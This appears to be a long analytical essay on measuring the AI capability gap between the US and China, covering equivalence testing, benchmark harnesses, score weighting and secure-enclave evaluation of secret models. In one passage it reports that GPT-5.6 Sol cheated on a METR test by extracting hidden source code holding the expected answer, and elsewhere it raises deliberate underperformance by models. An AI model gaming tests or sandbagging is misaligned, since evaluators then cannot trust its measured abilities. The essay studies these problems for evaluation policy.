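| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five domains | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | four domains | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 |
| The Straits Times, from CAISI | GLM-5.3 | cyber | about 4 |
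| Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |
| The Decoder, from Lyptus | open models | cyber | about 5.7 |
| Tom's Hardware, from Mozilla | open-weight models | general | 3 to 6 |
| 虎嗅网, from the think tank | Chinese models | general | 3 to 12 |

Half of these rows cover only cyber skills, which readers easily overlook. Tom's Hardware, for example, presents Epoch AI's cyber estimate as a gap in overall intelligence.

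Comparing open models with closed ones is also different from comparing Chinese models with American ones, although the two comparisons currently cover much the same models because the leading Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading American ones don't. The House Homeland Security Committee complains in a joint report (2026) that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the lag of open models behind closed ones would no longer measure China's lag behind the United States.

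Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which can't be converted into months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. In late November, however, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a shortfall of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware. It adds that the firm had recently changed its method in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

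Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third on the same firm's index in July and ninth by mid-September, after several US companies released new models. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

### Objections to CAISI's method

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the countries widening over time. It says the centre probably has a political agenda and notes that the gap had stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index. The suspicion of motive is fair, but the difference in scales alone could produce this disagreement. Suppose a Chinese model solves 50% of some tasks and an American one 75%, and a year later their successors solve 80% and 96%. The gap has narrowed from 25 percentage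 points to 16, but the American model's odds of solving a task have gone from three times the Chinese model's to six times. CAISI's scale is based on odds, so it would show the United States pulling away, while a chart of percentages would show China catching up.

A more technical doubt is whether item response theory suits AI evaluation. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often look quite unlike the data from human exams, for which the method was designed. An exam board may have thousands of candidates, while CAISI had 35 models, many from the same few companies.

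CAISI uses the simplest version of the method, which rates a model's overall ability with one number. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, even though Opus is rated about 200 points higher and so should be more likely to solve any task. The margins are small and the tests are short (one has 30 problems), so chance may have helped V4 Pro, but the formula predicts a clear lead for Opus. CAISI says it chose this version for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". The separate cyber scale that it introduced by July is a partial remedy. GLM-5.2 lags by four months on one scale and six on the other, which suggests that a single number missed some differences in ability.

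The measured gap also depends on weighting every domain equally. V4 Pro's rating used only one cyber test and one abstract reasoning test, so those two benchmarks carried two fifths of the weight. Both were among its worst results, and one of the scores was partly an estimate. A government that cared mainly about science and mathematics could find a much shorter lag with the same formula and data by giving those subjects more weight.

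A model's high score may also overstate its country's ability to develop such models independently. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Several leading Chinese developers deny this, according to Tom's Hardware. A distilled model does have the skills it shows on a test, so the measured lag is correct for the present. But if the committee is right, the lag could grow once American companies block distillation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimated lag of nine months if they succeed.

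### Testing without consent

CAISI didn't need permission from anyone in China for its evaluations. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions or alter the model's answers during the test.

UK AISI and the US body CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. They say the model's hosting setup limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from one benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for any other model.

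Chinese testers are in a weaker position, because the strongest US models are available mainly through services that their developers control. A laboratory in Shanghai would have to send its questions to the American company's servers and test the model with its safeguards on. CAISI tested US models with the outer layer of safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public versions don't offer that option, so Chinese testers could not have repeated the comparison on equal terms. CAISI's own access to Chinese models depends on companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, American testers would also need the owners' cooperation.

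## What test results would show that two countries are level?

CAISI's eight-month estimate is evidence that two countries' models differ. Showing that two models are level is harder, because a test that is too small can miss a real difference. Suppose state A's model can solve 70% of the tasks in some field, state B's can solve 60%, and testers give each model 50 tasks. With so few tasks, chance affects both scores so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference (a range that would contain the true value in 95% of such tests) is nearly 40 points wide. The testers would find "no significant difference" about four times in five, even though the models are ten points apart.

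Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that this mistake was common in psychology. The words "no effect" appeared in 108 articles in one journal, and in almost all of them the researchers had only failed to find a significant difference. If a treaty counted such a failure as parity, a state that wanted a finding of parity would have an incentive to keep the tests small and noisy.

### Agreeing a margin first

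Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The parties first agree on a margin, the largest difference they will treat as none. The testers then assume that the models differ by at least that much and check whether the data rule this out. They must rule out both that A leads by the margin or more and that B does. If they accept a 5% risk of error on each, they can declare the models equivalent only when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

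CAISI's ratings of DeepSeek V4 Pro (800 ± 28) and GPT-5.4 mini (749 ± 46), a cheaper OpenAI model, make a convenient example. CAISI calls the two ratings similar but states no margin. The ± figures are 95% margins of error, or 1.96 standard errors, so the standard errors are 14.3 and 23.5. If the errors are independent, then:

standard error of the difference = √(14.3² + 23.5²) ≈ 27.5

90% interval = 51 ± 1.645 × 27.5 ≈ 6 to 96

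The models are therefore equivalent at a margin of 100 points but not at 75. The result at 75 doesn't show that they are unequal either, because the usual 95% interval, −3 to 105, includes zero. Lakens calls a result undetermined when it shows neither equivalence nor a significant difference. A treaty would have to specify what happens after an undetermined result, since a state that disliked the likely answer could get one by allowing too little testing.

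Both models attempted many of the same tasks, so some of the error is probably common to both and cancels out in the comparison, which would narrow the interval. But CAISI has no score for GPT-5.4 mini on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro did badly. Without that test, V4 Pro's rating would probably be higher and the gap wider.

On CAISI's scale, a 100-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 1.7, and a 75-point lead by about 1.5. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the stronger one has a 63% chance with a 100-point lead and a 60% chance with a 75-point lead. The best US models have recently gained nearly 60 points a month, so a 100-point lead equals roughly seven weeks of progress, and a 75-point lead under six weeks.

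Whether such a lead matters depends on the work. If a cyber attack has ten steps that must all succeed at the first try, and B's model manages each step 90% of the time, it would complete the attack 35% of the time. A model 100 points better would complete it 54% of the time. A government worried about its power grid might refuse that margin, while one worried about office productivity might not care. *baymedr*, a paper on software for analysing clinical trials, says that setting the margin "is not a statistical question" and leaves it to experts or regulators. Rival states have no regulator above them, so they would have to negotiate the margin.

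### What a narrow margin costs

Negotiators would also need to know how many tasks each margin requires. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studies a related claim, that a compressed model is as good as the original. None of the 16 published claims that Singh audited included a margin stated in advance. By Singh's formula, testers need 2,164 questions from the exam set MMLU to confirm that two models are within 2 points of each other, and 8,656 to confirm that they are within 1, because halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

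These figures are somewhat too low. Singh intends the test to confirm equivalence 80% of the time when the models really are equal, but the formula allows for bad luck in only one direction, and the true chance is about 60%. Lakens's formula allows for both directions. Adapted to two models that attempt the same tasks, it gives:

n = 8.6 × d / m²

Here n is the number of tasks, d is the share of tasks that exactly one of the models solves, and m is the margin. Singh found that compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 12% of questions, and models built in different countries would presumably disagree more often. If two such models disagree on 30% of tasks, a 5-point margin requires about 1,000 tasks. CAISI's 285 cyber puzzles could support a margin of about 10 points, and its 30-problem mathematics test could support one of nearly 30 points. Repeated attempts at each task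 would reduce these margins a little.

### One model, several scores

The choice of test conditions can affect a score far more than the chance variation that a confidence interval covers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. The first harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Inspectors who tested two copies of Astra, one on each harness, would find a gap of about 37 points between identical models.

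TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

Developers and testers disagree about which harness is fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the consistent way to compare developers, and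 now publishes both scores.

For a treaty about what each side could do with its AI, OpenAI's argument is better, since a rival would face the model with its best tools attached. The shared harness is still worth running because if two models score about the same on it but far apart on their own harnesses, the gap comes from the software around the model, which the weaker side may be able to improve without training a new model. Even a short instruction can affect scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that explains how to format an answer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

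Scoring rules can change a model's result even when its behavior stays the same. On one mathematics test, Singh changed only the filter that picks the final answer out of the model's text, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, faced a harder choice when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on a test of its time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert hours, that it completes half the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

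| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last is more than four doublings above the first. If time horizons double about every six months, as Lyptus Research found for hacking tasks, the choice of rule can change the result by more than two years of progress, far more than any estimate of China's lag.

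Each rule is defensible. A model that finds a flaw in a test hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding flaws is itself a skill that a rival might fear. The choice of rule also affects the two sides unequally. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness, so counting cheating as failure would lower that model's score more than those of most of its rivals. The parties would have to agree on the rule before they knew whose model cheated more.

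### Which tests, and how much each counts

Two countries' models can have equal overall scores and still differ widely in particular domains, and the overall scores depend on how the domains are weighted. The next table averages CAISI's May scores for V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 within each of five domains, then combines the domains in three ways. Averaging percentages is cruder than CAISI's own method, but it makes the effect easy to see.

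| Weights | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each domain | 63.1 | 70.7 | 7.7 |
| 40% science, 40% mathematics, the rest shared equally | 80.5 | 82.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% cyber, the rest shared equally | 51.4 | 61.5 | 10.0 |

With a 5-point margin, and ignoring sampling error, the models would be level under the second set of weights and unequal under the other two. Negotiators would have no standard weights to use, because there is no agreed way to convert a point in mathematics or cyber into military or economic strength. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluations as still in its early stages.

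The alternative is a profile, which requires the models to be equivalent in each domain. This prevents a state from offsetting a dangerous lead in cyber with weakness in chemistry, but equal models would often fail by chance. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of confirming equality, two equal models pass all five about a third of the time. Testers would need more tasks in each domain, or the parties could accept wider margins for each domain and a narrow one for the total score.

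Domains may also need to be split into separate skills. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the US frontier on narrow cyber skills than on long attacks against simulated networks, so a single margin for cyber would be misleading.

The language of a test could also favour one side. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, counts a model's scores in the two languages as equivalent if they fall within a 10-point margin. All 12 models that scored high enough to compare were equivalent. Four of them showed a statistically significant difference, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In a side analysis of cipher puzzles, however, a DeepSeek model beat a Gemini model at all three levels of difficulty in English and lost at all three in Korean. A third model, Qwen, scored about the same in both languages, so the Korean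 puzzles weren't simply harder. This is only one type of puzzle, and Korean is neither side's language, but a test suite for the United States and China would need the same check in English and Chinese.

Where the tasks come from may matter less, since Chinese models do very well on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which all draw on American student contests or practice versions of them.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

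Two models that both score near 100% on a test will easily pass an equivalence test. On the OTIS-AIME mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 97.1%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 4 points, inside a 5-point margin, so under a treaty that tested only mathematics the two would count as level. But on PortBench, a harder software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and the interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 29 points.

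In medical research too, failing to find a difference between two treatments proves little. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, lists as one reason "lack of assay sensitivity", which means that a study can't detect a real difference.

Testers could check whether their tests can detect a real gap by including two models that they already know to be unequal. In CAISI's May results, GPT-5.5 is rated 511 points above GPT-5.4 mini, yet their average scores on the three mathematics tests are only about 7 points apart. With a 10-point margin, testers would very likely declare the two models equivalent on those tests, so the tests are unfit for judging parity between frontier models.

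Two models that both score near zero also look equal. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI, so the test could hardly have separated it from a much weaker model. Within months, the same games were nearly too easy for Astra, at least on its own harness.

### How long a finding lasts

V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were equivalent at a margin of 100 points, with about 4 points to spare. If one side stood still while the other gained nearly 60 points a month, those 4 points would be gone in about two days. Real progress comes in jumps, when a developer releases a new model, so a finding might hold for weeks and then suddenly fail. Annual tests would be of little use. At the recent rate, the US frontier would have gained nearly 300 points, three times the 100-point margin, between CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026.

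It would make more sense to test whenever either side finishes a new frontier model, and to give every finding an expiry date. But quick tests are less precise. The rapid joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI produced a wide interval for its overall cyber ability because it used only 41 tasks for that estimate. A wide interval makes equivalence harder to show, so quick tests would often fail to settle whether the two countries are level.

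The parties could instead judge parity on the average gap over several tests, so that one release by either side wouldn't upset the agreement. This suits a contest in which the lead changes hands, but it wouldn't reassure a government that feared what the other side might do while ahead.

### Should the two states write the tests together?

Each government can now quote whichever index suits it. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model scoring 81.1 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, and Anthropic's scoring 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a gap of 18 points on Artificial Analysis's index. If "level" means within 5 points, the countries were level in October and far apart in November, but the test, the models and the date had all changed, so nobody can say how much of the difference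 was due to progress.

The two countries could settle much of this question before testing by writing the suite together. Committing to a suite in advance, as CAISI did, stops an evaluator from picking flattering tests after seeing the results, but not from picking them beforehand, so both sides need a say in what it includes. The British and American institutes have shown that two governments can run a test together, although they are allies and were testing a third country's model.

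The main objection is that both states would know the questions and could train their models on them. They could instead agree on a program that generates questions from random numbers, and draw those numbers only on the day of the test. *NOLLI* builds some of its puzzles from random seeds. But a developer could still train a model on other questions from the same program, and puzzles are easier to generate than realistic software projects or network attacks.

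Alternatively, each state could write half of the tasks in secret. Both models would take both halves, and the treaty would require them to be equivalent on each half. Suppose A's model leads by 12 points on A's tasks and trails by 2 on B's. The average lead is 5 points, but the 14-point difference between the halves suggests that at least one side wrote tasks to suit its own model, or trained on them. Nobody would see that difference with a single shared list. This arrangement seems better, though it doubles the number of tasks needed for a given margin.

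The parties could agree on lasting rules for the margin, the weights, the harnesses, the treatment of cheating, and the score at which a test is retired. The questions themselves would have to change, because they would soon become too easy for the models. A trial on models that both countries have already released would show how often the models' results differ, and therefore how many tasks a test needs for the chosen margin. When a test is replaced, both models could take the old and new versions once, so that neither side could present a shift in scores caused by the new test as a change in the balance between the countries.

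## How could a rival test a secret model without learning its secrets?

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro as it chose because DeepSeek had published the weights. A parity agreement would also have to cover models that exist only on a developer's own servers. The owner of such a model won't give a rival the weights, and the rival won't give the owner its test questions, but the test has to run on a computer that has both. Whether a test is possible depends on how much access to the model the tester needs and on who controls that computer.

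### Four levels of access

| Access | What the tester can do | What the owner gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Score finished work, and try other prompts and tools | Worked answers that could help train a rival's model |
| Token probabilities | See how close the model came to answers it didn't give | Richer training material, and clues to the model's design |
| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model on similar tasks and see whether its scores rise | How the model responds to training, and perhaps a version without its safeguards |
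| Full weights | Examine or alter the model's internal activity, and repeat a test exactly | The model itself |

A test is more sensitive if the tester can see the probability the model assigns to each answer. If a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, a tester who sees only its answer records a failure. The probabilities might show 45% for the wrong option and 40% for the right one, which means the model nearly has the skill.

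They also reveal something about how the owner built the model. In its last step, a transformer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the internal list has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores the model can produce is then a mixture of the same 8,000 basic lists. A tester who collects somewhat more than 8,000 complete lists of scores can work out the length of the internal list, which is one of the main dimensions of the design. The owner can make this harder by returning only the few most probable tokens.

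Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, which matters most when a tester suspects deliberate underperformance. If the owner runs the fine-tuning, the weights stay with the owner, but the tester has to send its training examples. A tester with the full weights can run the fine-tuning itself and send nothing. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that some outside evaluators, mainly those with close ties to the developer, get access to weights for high-stakes tests. They know of no case in which a developer gave an outsider a readable copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep the test questions secret.

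### What each side could lose

Besides theft of the weights, the owner would fear that the tester could train its own model on the answers. An agent can easily write 200,000 tokens on one long task, so a test of 1,000 such tasks would give the tester 200 million tokens of the model's best reasoning. That could be useful for post-training, which uses sets of worked examples far smaller than the trillions of tokens in the first stage of training. A promise not to train on the answers would be hard to check. The state with the better model would also lose more, since its answers would teach the other side more than it would learn from theirs.

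The obvious danger for the tester is that the owner trains the model on the questions, which can happen by accident. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that test data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

Some test questions also need to be kept secret. A test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon needs a marking scheme, and a good marking scheme is partly a guide to making the weapon. Questions about breaking into one type of power-station controller would suggest that the tester's government plans to attack such controllers, or fears an attack on its own. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that a precise test of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Elicitation methods can be valuable too. Bucknall and colleagues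 cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now built into some developers' products.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on verification research or shared safety protocols. They suggest that rivals concentrate on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Such tests would be a sensible way to start building working relations, but governments would learn little about parity from them because they would leave out the subjects that worry governments most.

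### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the operator and signs a record of the software it runs. Both sides send their encrypted secrets to an enclave that neither can look into, and a program both have approved runs the test there. The signed record relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Any change to a file changes its hash.

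Trask and colleagues describe a procedure much like the one that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out. In outline:

1. **The maker gives each chip an identity.** It burns a secret number into the chip, which derives a private signing key from it. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
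2. **One side starts the enclave.** The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. As each layer of software loads, the layer beneath it computes its hash.
3. **The chip signs a report.** The report contains the hashes and a new public key for sending data to this enclave. The signed statement is an attestation.
4. **Each side checks the report for itself.** It checks the maker's certificate, and a random number it has just sent, which shows that the report isn't an old one. It also compares the hashes with those it gets by building the software from published source code.
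5. **Each side sends its secrets.** The owner encrypts the weights, and the tester encrypts the questions and the marking script. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
6. **The enclave runs the test.** The model answers, the script marks the answers, and a score comes out. The chip signs it together with the hashes of the model and the test, so neither side can later claim that the score belongs to a different model.
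7. **The enclave shuts down.** The memory key disappears, and whatever remains in memory is unreadable.

The side that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special power. Proving that the owner loaded its best model is a separate problem.

Step 4 is awkward when the programs are secret, as the code that runs a frontier model usually is. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list contains ordinary operations from public machine-learning libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data out of the enclave.

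The score is then the main way information can leak, and it can't leak much. A score from 0 to 100 with two decimal places can take 10,001 values, so it carries about 13 bits of information, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. Even if a dishonest tester hid a piece of the weights in every score, copying the model would take about 600 billion tests. The test questions are harder to keep secret. An owner could train its model to fail in a telltale pattern whenever a question mentions a certain pathogen, and a single score might then reveal that the pathogen is on the test.

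Two states judging parity could release even less than a score. Trask and colleagues mention a puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. If both countries' models took the same test in one enclave, the program could run the equivalence test and release one of three verdicts: equivalent, different or undetermined. Neither government would learn how capable the other's model was in absolute terms. The drawback is that both sets of weights would be in the same machine.

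### Three pilots

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data, ran the first trial between a government body and an AI company, with Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the test itself took under two hours, and that the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides approved. Nothing secret was at stake, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the biology questions were public. Trask and colleagues report that the trial used five of them. Anthropic could read the institute's test code, but the set-up hid the questions.

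Schnabl and colleagues published their prototype in June 2025. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in an enclave that Amazon offers on ordinary processors, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public test sets. The enclave had so little memory that they had to compress the model, storing each weight in four bits instead of 16.

| | Enclave | Same type of processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
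|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure fits the ordinary processor without an enclave. By their own prices, the enclave cost 48 times as much. At 1.84 tokens a second, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens would need 30 hours for one task. Accuracy was 7.5 points lower than on the graphics chip. They attribute this to the compression and a shorter limit on the text the model could read at once. A loss of that size would exceed a 5-point parity margin, so a treaty would have to ban compression for the test or impose it equally.

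*Double Blind Evals* describes the first test of this kind in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small 2025 model whose weights it has never published. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had been given them before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, handled the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private set of questions on the same model. Everything ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud.

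Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article rather than their own measurements. They say the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The pilot fell short of the procedure above in several ways that would matter to rivals:

- Removing Google's proprietary code from the model's software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.
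- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because the build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.
- AVERI's staff read the model's answers. A rival in their place could have trained a model on them.

Google also owned the model and operated the computer. AVERI had reason to trust Google, since the company had volunteered for the exercise and had a reputation to lose, but a foreign ministry would want stronger assurance.

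### Would it hold against a hostile state?

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using enclaves means assuming the chip maker and the computer's operator won't collude against the user. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, says a user has to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, issues authentic certificates, and has written security firmware without exploitable flaws. AMD and the enclave makers in all three pilots (Amazon, Intel and Nvidia) are American companies.

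A Chinese official might suspect that the US government could compel one of these companies to help. With the maker's certification key, an intelligence agency could issue a valid certificate for a signing key that it kept on an ordinary computer. The report would pass China's checks, and China would upload its weights to a machine that the agency could read. None of these authors reports that any government has done this, but a state would have to plan for it before uploading its best model. Trask and colleagues argue that the closed firmware at the lowest level is safer than it sounds, because it is identical for every customer and so can't target one victim. That argument eases the worry about a rogue cloud operator, but a forged certificate would remain a risk.

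Outsiders can't easily check the designs either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's enclaves, had to infer the role of one security component partly from the company's patents.

American officials would have less reason to distrust the maker, but they would worry about where the machine was. In late 2025 several groups of researchers showed that anyone who can open a server can break its enclaves cheaply. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. In the TEE.fail attack, a small device called an interposer sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. The attacker can't read the data directly but can see when values repeat, and can use these patterns to work out secrets, including the key that signs attestation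 reports.

With that key, the attacker can sign false reports. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection, letting an attacker run AI work without an enclave while appearing to have one. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, as did the equipment for an earlier attack called WireTap, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a technical forum. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says TEE.fail takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system, as the state hosting the test already would.

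A fix is unlikely soon. Sakurai writes that it would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and that an older consumer design that resisted such attacks is no longer made, partly because it was slow. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a remedy. AMD has added a start-up check for a related memory attack, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that a cheap interposer has already evaded it. That paper also describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips, in which researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and then read out the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key.

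Sakurai proposes verifying who looks after the machine. An organisation would sign a certificate for the identity number of each chip in its buildings, and a user would check that the chip in the attestation report has a certificate. The check takes a few milliseconds and works with enclaves from several makers. But the proposal does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, and in a test between rival states, the attacker may be the organisation itself.

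Repeating a test on enclaves from different makers would make the score harder to fake but increase the risk of a leak. Schnabl and colleagues point out that parties can do this and each rely on the attestation it trusts. If China had a suitable enclave of its own, each state could rely on the result from its own country's chips. But both machines would then have held the weights and questions, and breaking either one would be enough to leak them.

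### Large models and complicated tests

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a leading model, so the model must be split across several chips. Until recently this was a serious obstacle, because the H100's enclave did not protect chips working together. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that H100s leave unprotected both the data passing directly between them and the data in each chip's own memory, and that Nvidia's next generation encrypts both.

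That generation now works at a useful scale. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion weights in an enclave covering a whole server. With the enclave on, the model produced about 1.5% fewer tokens per second on four B200 chips and about 3% fewer on eight. When the software was poorly configured, the slowdown was 30 to 40%. A slowdown would make a test take longer but wouldn't lower the score, as long as the test sets a limit on tokens rather than hours. Eight B200s have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, at about 183 gigabytes each. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so they would fit with room left for working data.

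Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. They did not measure enclaves that span several servers, which Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need. Their server also depends on Intel's enclave technology, which TEE.fail broke.

Fine-tuning inside an enclave looks practical, since Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight chips was only 10 to 13% slower. But training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, unless the tester adjusts only a small part of the model. It would be harder for the parties to decide which code to approve in advance and what the tester may see during training, as Scher and Thiergart note.

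Tests in which the model uses tools raise a similar difficulty. The model can't browse the internet from inside a sealed enclave, because an open connection could carry secrets out. The parties could load a simulated company network into the enclave for the model to attack, but both would have to agree on every piece of software in it.

Blind testing also makes it harder to elicit a model's full ability, because testers can't read its failures and adjust. In Singh's example of the answer filter, a tester who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model was weak. Trask and colleagues let each side practise on a mock version of the other's model, which should catch formatting errors but not the quirks of the real one. Scher and Thiergart suggest a jointly built "evaluations bot", an AI system that would experiment with the model and fine-tune it inside the sealed environment,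 then report only the result. In 2024 they thought such a system might take one to four years to develop. They also warned that an AI capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy enough.

### Guarded buildings, inspectors and new chips

Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states, and they consider other ways to run a test. The table compares these alternatives with a commercial enclave.

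| Arrangement | What both sides have to trust | Fine-tuning and tools | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial enclave | The chip maker, and whoever holds the machine | Only what both approve in advance | Now, for one server |
| Jointly trusted data centre | The building, its staff and its equipment | Yes | Needs agreement and preparation |
| Inspectors beside the developer's staff | That the inspectors see the real system | Yes, if they have access to the code | Now |
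| Purpose-built secure hardware | An open design, a sealed case and the factory | Yes, within programmed rules | Needs years of research |

A jointly trusted data centre is one that both sides believe is very unlikely to leak. They might put it in a third country, guard it together and cut it off from outside networks. The tester's staff could then work with the model directly, fine-tune it and read its answers. Guards can stop someone from carrying out a terabyte of weights, but they can't stop staff from remembering a training method, which may fit on one page. Since methods account for much of the difference between states with equal chips, the owner could lose its advantage even if its weights stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues add that either side could hide a backdoor in jointly built equipment. They suggest developing verification software in the open and paying rewards to people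 who find flaws.

Inspectors need no new technology. They could watch the developer's staff run the tests, or repeat some of them and compare the results. For a related task, Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. But inspectors have to see enough to know that the test is real, and whatever they see may be valuable. Bucknall and colleagues note that inspectors in a data centre might learn which security systems protect it. The tester's questions would also have to run on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them.

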